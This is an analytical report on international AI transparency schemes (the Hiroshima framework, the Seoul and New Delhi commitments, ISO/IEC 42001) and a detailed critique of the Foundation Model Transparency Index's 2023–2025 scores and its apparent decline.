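The OECD reviewed the first 20 organisations to report in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and summarised the review in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society and had more advanced tests. Companies that sell to consumers published model or system cards, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Several participants said that preparing the report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together. The OECD acknowledged that comparability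 was "sometimes limited".

Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they feared it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This is a reasonable worry for a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits a weakness could look worse than one that stays silent. But the G7 wanted the reports to make companies' practices comparable, which would also allow readers to rank them.

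The OECD (2025) announced its review under a headline about "growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers". One round of reports cannot show growth, because there was no earlier round to compare it with. Companies with little to disclose could also choose not to file.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* addresses some of these complaints. It marks which questions are for developers and which are for businesses that use AI, adds questions about AI agents, and replaces many open questions with checkboxes. Readers can now count how many companies hire outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses.

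But a tick shows little about how thorough the work was. According to Google's 2025 report, some outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 full-time and others spent one or two days a week on it, yet either would earn the same tick. On training data, a developer now ticks the ways it shares information, such as "public documentation", and links to anything it has published, but it still does not have to describe the data.

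### The case for the Hiroshima framework

Supporters value the framework mainly as a common language. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, makes this argument in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 post on the OECD's website. She considers fragmented regulation the main threat to responsible use of AI, because countries define risk and transparency differently and companies must satisfy all of them. She argues that a shared set of questions would let a company describe its practices once, in terms that regulators and customers everywhere understand. Salesforce was among the first to report and helped develop version 2.0.

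This benefit would be much larger if regulators accepted a Hiroshima report in place of their own forms, but the OECD tells participants that filing does not count as compliance with any other framework. For now, Salesforce has one more report to write, and the company saves work only if it can reuse the answers elsewhere or customers accept the report instead of sending their own questionnaires.

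The framework could still help companies internally. Writing down who can stop a product launch may reveal that nobody has that power, and a smaller company can learn from how Google or Microsoft organises its testing. Bogen and colleagues consider these benefits real, but warn that without evidence of how companies carry out the practices they describe, readers and companies may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise.

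### Seoul: a promise to publish safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain when the company would consider a severe risk intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. If the company could not do so for a model, it would not develop or deploy that model. The signatories included Zhipu, a developer from China, a country that the Hiroshima framework excludes. Four more companies joined later.

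METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which signatories have published a framework. In August 2024, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found detailed policies from three of the original 16 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), all published before the summit. The March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, counted 12 of 20 companies, and the December 2025 update also counted 12.

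METR collects public documents without endorsing their content, so a weak framework counts as much as a strong one. Its online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the other eight signatories. Six had published nothing: Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax). IBM had summarised its general AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

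A count of public documents can miss private ones. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice and may have sent the AI Office a safety framework that METR cannot see, but a private submission would not meet the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own danger thresholds, so a company could publish a framework and keep its promise without giving readers a way to compare its models with a competitor's. The commitments also include no outside check of whether companies follow their frameworks and, unlike California's SB 53, no fines for violations.

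### New Delhi: usage statistics and language tests

By the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, governments had shifted their focus from AI safety to adoption and economic development, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The companies' promises changed accordingly. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that they made voluntary agreements called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* names Sarvam and Soket among the Indian companies that joined leading developers in making them.

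Companies have made two commitments. The first is to publish statistics, based on anonymised data, about how people use their AI, which could help governments understand AI's effects on jobs. The second is to work with local organisations to test their models in more languages and cultural settings.

Anthropic has published six reports of usage data since February 2025, covering the kinds of work people do with Claude. But the commitment allows one company to report usage by occupation and another by country, in which case nobody could add the figures together. The OECD has included both commitments in version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire, which asks whether a company publishes such statistics and where to find them.

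### A treaty, a certificate and the UN

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on the first day. China did not take part in the drafting. The treaty covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them, and each country decides how to address the risks from other private companies. Governments must report to the treaty's other members on what they have done, but the treaty itself does not require developers to report to anyone.

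Two international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard and can withdraw the certificate if it no longer does. Anthropic is certified, and Google says it contributed to the standard.

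ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has the outside check that the Hiroshima framework lacks. It also has a wider reach, because the standards bodies of the United States, China and the main European countries all belong to ISO. However, a certificate shows the public that a company has a process for assessing risks, but not what the assessments found. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and the auditor's report is normally private.

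The most widely supported texts set the fewest requirements. The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, call on organisations that build or use AI to provide meaningful information suited to the context. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them. In 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that also calls for transparency and accountability. It had the support of 193 countries, including China. Both texts guide governments in writing laws, but neither gives developers a reporting form or a filing deadline.

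In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts will summarise AI research each year, and the Dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Neither can require a company to hand over records. A reporting standard would help the panel, because without one its experts depend on what developers choose to publish.

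The table applies the five parts of a reporting standard to each text.

| Text | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Outside check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Volunteers in eligible countries | Mostly practices, with few common measurements | The public | Completeness only | Removal from a list |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | A safety framework with the company's own thresholds | The public; some details to governments | None | Bad publicity |
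| New Delhi commitments | Companies that joined | Usage statistics and language tests | Mainly the public | None | Bad publicity |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments | Steps taken under the treaty | Other members | Review by other members | None for developers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek a certificate | Management processes | An auditor | The auditor | Loss of the certificate |
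| OECD and UNESCO principles | No developer | Nothing specific | Nobody | None for developers | None for developers |
| UN panel and dialogue | No developer | Nothing | Nobody | None | None |

Suppose Brazil's health ministry wants to know whether outsiders have tested the latest models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for their ability to help someone make a dangerous virus. The ministry could learn from the Hiroshima reports whether OpenAI and Google use outside testers, but the reports do not have to include results for a particular model. OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks would show what each company considers a dangerous result. DeepSeek has neither filed a Hiroshima report nor signed the Seoul commitments. An ISO certificate would not answer the question for any of the three. The ministry would have to read what each developer had published about its model and judge whether the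 tests were comparable.

### How much have developers' reports converged?

The best argument that a standard is emerging is that companies' safety frameworks already resemble each other. In September 2023, there was no common template for these frameworks. By March 2025, METR could describe elements shared across those of 12 companies. These frameworks explain how a company will test its models for severe risks, protect the weights from theft, add safeguards before release and hold its own staff to the policy. METR compared the first three and found that all covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

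International bodies also draw on one another's work. In version 2.0, the OECD refers to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments when it asks how companies decide that a risk is unreasonable. It also lists ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's Code of Practice and the Council of Europe convention among the texts a company might use. A company can therefore use one Hiroshima report to show its progress on several commitments.

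Anthropic already uses the same disclosures for several standards. It describes its practices on one set of web pages and marks which of them meet the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and other pledges, among which it reports "considerable overlap". In December 2025 it also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, although SB 53 does not mention manipulation. These closely match the four risks that developers assess under the EU's Code of Practice, so one document can serve regulators in both California and the EU.

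EU law may be driving much of this convergence. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary on the first Hiroshima reports, Hersey (2025) noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because it is easier than running separate systems. If it continues, the Code of Practice could become the common standard for companies that sell in Europe, without an international agreement.

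But even Anthropic uses more than one framework. Its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic says this policy reflects what it considers best practice, which can differ from what the law requires. Anyone who wants to know how the company would respond to a dangerous model has to read both documents.

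The companies' frameworks also converge mostly in the topics they cover. Two companies can each have a section on biological weapons but set different thresholds, use different tests and reach different conclusions about equally capable models. The convergence has barely reached China, whose three Seoul signatories had published no framework.

There is therefore no global standard in the sense of a set of rules that yields comparable answers from the leading developers in the United States, China and Europe. Developers still have something in common to work from. Most of the leading American developers now publish safety frameworks that address many of the same dangers, and several complete the same international questionnaire. However, they have not yet agreed on how to measure those dangers, and no international body checks their answers.

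## How is developers' transparency scored, and who discloses what?

Companies that filed Hiroshima reports objected to any ranking, but researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT rank AI developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company and its main model, and give one point for each yes.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the index. The third edition, described in CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), came out in December 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by 5 December 2026. Wan and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but it reports the 2025 scores.

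### From 23 companies to 13 scores

Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The last 36 concern its use and effects, though a few of these cover the company as a whole, such as whether it publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers.

In April 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven each agreed to write a report answering all the questions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six on request.

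The researchers used public documents to write reports for six other companies they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent built on Claude also searched these companies' websites. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, and the researchers decided every score themselves.

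The remaining ten companies have no score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to submit a report, and Zhipu and Stability AI did not reply. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Midjourney did not submit a report either, but it still received a score, one of the lowest in the index.

Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and had a week to make a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21's score rose the most, by 19 points.

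### What earns a point

The first indicator covers how the developer obtains its training data. The researchers list six methods and leave room for others. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point, naming four methods: existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data.

OpenAI did not get the point, probably because its answer left out details. The answer, in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, repeats a sentence from the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI wrote that it used diverse datasets, "including" information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. In that answer, OpenAI did not distinguish ready-made datasets from data it crawled itself, or say whether other models generated any of the data. The word "including" also means there may be sources that OpenAI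 did not name.

Other indicators require a number. To earn the point for training compute, a developer must give the total to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured that total. IBM multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by 6.8 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour, which gives 5.66 × 10^23 operations.

IBM used the same chip-hours to answer three more questions:

- **Energy:** each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, and IBM added 30% for cooling and other overheads, which gives 757 megawatt-hours.
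- **Carbon:** at the US average of 0.39 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this is about 295 tonnes.
- **Water:** at 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, measured at IBM's data centre, it is about 2.1 million litres.

Readers can check some of these figures. IBM reports 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and six times their product is 5.8 × 10^23 operations, close to IBM's total. But IBM also says it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, and that many chips running continuously would reach 832,102 chip-hours in about 45 days. The run may have paused, or used fewer chips for much of the time. The scorers gave IBM both points without commenting on the difference, because a company earns a point for disclosing the information, whether or not anyone has audited it.

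These figures are for a model called Granite 3.0 8B, although Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as the IBM model in the index.

### The scores

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
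| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

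The average score is 40.69, well below the previous year's 58, though the questions and the set of companies also changed. Without IBM, the average would be 36, and the median score, OpenAI's, is 35. The paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in some places, but higher scores elsewhere. The table uses the higher scores because only they produce the published average.

Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, so Amazon, which finished two points behind Google, could easily have scored higher.

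Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much each company prioritises it. If competition or lawsuits forced every developer to keep quiet, IBM could not have scored 95. This argument is stronger for small models than for the most capable ones. Training IBM's model took less than a hundredth of the American legal threshold of 10^26 operations, and IBM estimates that the model cost $10 million to build. A company that has spent far more on a model has more to lose by explaining how it built it. IBM's score therefore shows that a developer can answer nearly all the questions, but not that OpenAI or Google would lose as little as IBM did by answering them.

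### What developers disclose, and what they keep to themselves

The next table lists 15 subjects from least to most transparent, with the percentage of points earned in each. The average is for all 13 companies.

| Subject | Average | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties (size, languages, topics, access) | 15 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Usage data | 25 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
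| Compute, energy and water | 26 | 100 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 |
| Impact (products, customers, government use) | 29 | 86 | 29 | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| Data acquisition | 31 | 100 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 17 |
| Risks | 32 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 37 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Basic facts about the model | 38 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Access to the model | 40 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
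| Capabilities | 40 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 100 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 0 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Release and updates | 69 | 100 | 75 | 88 | 63 | 63 |
| Acceptable use policy | 69 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Companies are most open about information that their customers need or that protects the company legally. All 13 earned the points for disclosing their terms of use, a log of changes to the model, who may use it, and which uses are permitted or forbidden.

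Developers disclose much less about what goes into a model. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for inputs, and Anthropic earned three. Only IBM named the companies it licenses data from. Only IBM and Writer disclosed training compute or the model's total cost, which Writer put at $7 million to $8 million. Ten of the 13 developers disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta was an exception and estimated its carbon emissions from training at 1,999 tonnes. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models probably took the most compute disclosed the least about it.

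Test results are common but hard to check. Twelve companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much of the test data also appeared in its models' training data.

Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well these worked. Nobody outside the companies could repeat those tests. Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to test for risks.

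Companies also disclose little about how people use their models. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic did better than most on this because it had analysed a million conversations with Claude and published what people were using it for.

Companies with similar totals may disclose very different things. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but they had the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators, and both earned a point on only ten. That is about the overlap expected if their points had been assigned at random. DeepSeek described its model's design and training hardware, but disclosed nothing about its customers or what happened after release. OpenAI described its risk tests and its monitoring after release, but disclosed no basic facts about the model and nothing about compute. DeepSeek's disclosures would therefore be more useful to a researcher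 trying to reproduce a model, and OpenAI's to a hospital worried about misuse.

### Do some kinds of company disclose more?

Wan and colleagues also compare groups of companies. The groups are small, so the table below gives the average, the median, and the average without IBM. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of the most capable models.

| Group | Companies | Average | Average without IBM | Median |
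|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5 | 50 | 39 | 32 |
| Closed weights | 8 | 35 | 35 | 37 |
| Sell mainly to businesses | 4 | 68 | 59 | 69 |
| Sell to businesses and consumers | 7 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Sell mainly to consumers | 2 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| United States | 9 | 43 | 37 | 39 |
| China | 2 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Signed the EU Code of Practice, at least in part | 8 | 45 | 38 | 40 |
| Did not sign | 5 | 34 | 34 | 31 |
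| Frontier Model Forum members | 5 | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Not members | 8 | 42 | 35 | 29 |

Developers of open models scored 15 points higher on average than developers of closed ones, but the typical open developer scored slightly lower. IBM and AI21 account for the open group's higher average. More recent evidence also suggests that openness does little for transparency about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

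The difference between business and consumer companies is the largest, and it remains large when IBM is excluded. Part of it may be due to who wrote the reports, since all four business-focused companies wrote their own and most of the others did not. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36, so authorship cannot explain all of it.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build a product with it. A high score can also help win these customers. IBM advertised its result in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. Amazon is a weaker example because it scored only 39. It is in this group because a company counts as selling to both markets if it has a consumer app in Google's app store and also sells software developers direct access to its model.

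American companies generally scored higher than the two Chinese ones, but the two lowest scores were also American. Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same result on 88 indicators, so scoring both provides little more evidence about Chinese developers than scoring one. China has many other developers, and the three that the researchers also contacted, Zhipu, 01.AI and Baidu, did not take part.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher than those that did not, but most of that gap disappears when IBM is excluded. The Code cannot explain much of the rest, because it came out after the companies had written their reports. It is at least as likely that companies with more staff to write policies were also more willing to sign.

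The five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, one for rewarding people who report security flaws and one for its policy on deleting users' data. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

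Thirteen companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically. AI21, for example, sells to businesses, releases its weights, is based in Israel and did not sign the Code, so its score of 66 points affects all four comparisons.

### How far can the score be trusted?

Every indicator is worth one point, regardless of its importance. A company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing its train-test overlap, which would help readers judge whether to believe its test results. Subjects with more indicators also count for more in the total. Data acquisition has 12 indicators and risks have five, so a developer loses more than twice as many points for disclosing nothing about how it obtained its data as for disclosing nothing about its model's dangers. An investor, a novelist and a biosecurity researcher would each weight the indicators differently, so each would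 learn more from the answers on their own subject than from the total.

Yes-or-no scoring also gives no credit for partial disclosure. Meta disclosed the type of chip it used to train Llama 4 and the total chip-hours, but not the number of chips, so it earned nothing for hardware.

Companies can also earn points without revealing much. IBM earned five points, including those for the instructions, pay and location of workers, by stating that it did not train on its customers' data and had not acquired any new data from human workers. To get the same point for labour practices, a developer that does employ such workers must publish their pay, the main countries where they live and their protections, or say that it does not know them. IBM also named Scale as a source of licensed data, but the index's guidance gives Scale AI as an example of a supplier of new human-generated data, so IBM's labour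 points depend on how it classifies its purchases.

The researchers give similar credit when a contract forbids disclosure or when another company has the information. IBM earned the point on payments to data suppliers even though it could not reveal the terms of one contract. Writer earned every point for usage data, and IBM earned four out of five, partly because both companies explained that their business customers do not tell them how they use the models.

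These rules are defensible because a developer cannot publish energy figures that its cloud provider refuses to share, and it helps regulators to know who has them. But the rules also mean that a developer can score 95 without disclosing 95 facts about its model.

The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. On 59% of the input indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Some of these indicators cover facts that companies rarely publish unless asked, such as how they organise their model-building teams.

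Wan and colleagues tried to separate willingness to disclose from willingness to fill in the form. They looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group was therefore somewhat more transparent, but by much less than the overall scores suggest. The reports do give the public new information, because the index publishes them. But since only some companies wrote one, it is unfair to compare Anthropic's 46 directly with AI21's 66.

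The whole team works in the United States, and Wan and colleagues warn that some indicators may reflect American or Western ideas of accountability. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on monitoring after release, a category that includes coordination with government. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for both companies to reduce the risk of missing documents. Public chatbots in China go through a mostly confidential government review before launch, so the zeros may be fair scores for transparency without meaning that nobody supervises the companies.

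Some of the index's researchers disclose ties to the industry. Stanford's CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and IBM. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, according to the paper. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI, and Rishi Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The index publishes IBM's answers alongside the scorers' reasons, so anyone can check whether easier treatment helped IBM rank first. Google scored 41 despite its partnership.

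The scores also date quickly. They describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, and OpenAI has since withdrawn o3. All 13 models were on the market before the EU's and California's disclosure requirements took effect. The researchers matched several of their data questions to the EU's template for training-data summaries, so they expect the EU law to raise scores in future editions.

Some new disclosures would not earn a point, however. Anthropic earned no points for compute in 2025, and its December 2026 statement about Claude's training compute would not change that because it gives no figure for any particular model.

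## How much has transparency fallen?

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the fall came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The researchers also replaced most of the questions, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 result under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", and Wan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of the progress made in 2024.

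| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 |

### Different companies

Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025, and six of them also have one for 2023.

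| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The 2024 scores for AI21, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI match those that AI21 published when it advertised its own result. One passage in the 2025 paper gives Meta's drop since 2024 as 23 points, but Meta's score dropped by that amount since 2023.

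The breakdown below splits the fall in the average score, from 57.9 to 40.7, into three steps. It is a new calculation from the published scores and does not come from the index's papers.

1. Five companies or groups left the index after 2024: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the partnership behind the StarCoder model, which included Hugging Face and ServiceNow. They had averaged 62.6. Without them, the 2024 average would have been 55.3, which is 2.6 points lower.
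2. The nine remaining companies fell from an average of 55.3 to 49.2, a loss of 6.1 points.
3. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI received their first scores in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Including them lowered the average by another 8.5 points, to 40.7.

The same companies' lower scores therefore explain about 6 of the 17 points, and the new line-up explains the other 11.

Nobody had scored the four newcomers before, so their low scores are not evidence that any company cut back. The scores still matter to the public, because if many people switch from a fairly transparent developer's model to DeepSeek's or xAI's, they know less about the AI they use, even if no developer has changed its practices. The 2025 average reasonably represents the developers that were prominent that year, but comparing it with the 2024 average doesn't show how those developers changed.

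Even the six-point average fall depends heavily on individual companies. Seven of the nine lost a total of 102 points, while IBM and Writer together gained 47. Without IBM, the average fall would be 10.8 points, and without Mistral it would be 2.3. The gap between IBM and Meta grew from four points in 2024 to 64 in 2025, so their average is no longer close to either company's score.

### Why 2024 was such a high starting point

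The researchers scored eight developers on the same 100 questions in both 2023 and 2024, and all eight improved, by 19 points on average, so the rise in 2024 did not come from a change of companies. However, the researchers changed how they collected the answers. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked each company to write a report, which could include facts it had never published, and then they published the reports.

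Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, found that new information companies disclosed during the scoring process added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44. This information therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise, though that share is only an estimate because the 2024 edition also covered more companies than the first.

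Three companies submitted the same model in both years, which gives a cleaner comparison:

- AI21's score for Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75. During the process, the company published its first model card for it.
- Meta's score for Llama 2 rose from 54 to 60.
- OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose from 48 to 49. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was not accurate enough.

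Some of the new information was valuable. Six companies disclosed new information about their compute use, and four about their energy use. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), companies' share of the available points on compute rose from 17% to 51%.

Other gains required little disclosure. The share of points for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, partly because three developers said they used no outside workers. Among the other 11 developers, the share was 36%. Only one company that used outside workers disclosed their wages.

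Companies also chose which model to submit in 2024. The researchers asked for each company's most important model but could not check the choice, and they acknowledged that a company might pick its most transparent one instead. Microsoft submitted Phi-2, a small open model. The top score, 85, went to StarCoder, submitted by a partnership that included Hugging Face, whose 2023 score was for a model from a different project.

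Some disclosures became rarer even in 2024. Developers earned 7% of the points for giving outsiders access to training data, down from 20%. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a later version of the paper by Bommasani and colleagues, shows that Google's score on data fell by 20 percentage points after it submitted a newer model.

In 2024, the index measured what companies would disclose when researchers asked them 100 specific questions, so it depended on companies agreeing to answer. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

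Part of that fall also comes from a change in which companies the researchers contacted. In 2025 they approached several that they had not approached the year before, including Apple, Nvidia and Baidu. Of the 14 companies that wrote a report in 2024, the researchers contacted at least 11 again, and seven agreed to participate. Participation among earlier participants therefore fell to at most 64%, a clear decline but smaller than the one in the headline figures.

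Seven companies wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025, and their average score barely changed, from 56.0 to 54.1. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and their average fell from 53 to 32. Those two companies account for 42 of the net 55 points the nine companies lost.

The change of method could explain Anthropic's entire five-point drop, which is much smaller than the 14 points that new information added to the average score in 2024. Anthropic's staff discussed the 2025 draft with the researchers at length, so Wan and colleagues are unsure whether the company put more or less effort into the process than before. Mistral's 37-point drop is probably too large for the change of method alone to explain.

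### Different questions

Stanford CRFM had planned from the start to revise the questions as the industry changed. It first did so in the 2025 edition, and several questions became harder. In 2024, a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. It also now had to publish the code and prompts to earn a point for tests that outsiders can repeat.

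The researchers also merged some questions. In 2024, six indicators covered basic facts about a model. In 2025, companies had to disclose its size, architecture, components, and types of input and output to earn a single indicator. A company that disclosed everything except the size would have earned most of the points in 2024 and none for that indicator in 2025. Two of the easiest topics in 2024, the user interface (93%) and the protection of users' data (88%), no longer had their own categories.

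Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and they could now get credit for facts that another company holds. Wan and colleagues did not score any company under both sets of questions, so the net effect of the changes is unknown.

The next table compares the share of points that companies earned on seven topics. It covers all the companies in each edition, so the set of companies also differs between editions.

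| Topic | 2024 | 2025 | What happened to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 89% | 40% | Stricter, with a new one on train-test overlap |
| Basic facts about the model | 89% | 38% | Several merged, others added |
| Compute | 51% | 26% | Largely the same |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 69% | 67% | One kept, the others changed |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 31% | 37% | Mostly rewritten |
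| Acceptable use policy | 57% | 69% | Same focus, some replaced |
| Impact | 15% | 29% | One kept, the others replaced |

The two largest falls are in topics where the researchers clearly made the criteria stricter, so they are weak evidence of how companies' behaviour changed. The rise on impact is no better as evidence, because nearly all the questions on that topic are new.

The compute scores are better evidence because the compute questions changed least. Newly added companies explain only part of the fall, since the nine companies scored in both years averaged 30% on compute in 2025. IBM and Writer each earned every compute point, and the other seven averaged 9%. AI21's share of the compute points rose by 86 percentage points in 2024, so it must have earned at least six of the seven that year. In 2025 it earned two of nine.

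### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

The most direct evidence of decline comes from companies that disclosed a type of information about one model and withheld it for the next. Wan and colleagues give examples from five companies.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
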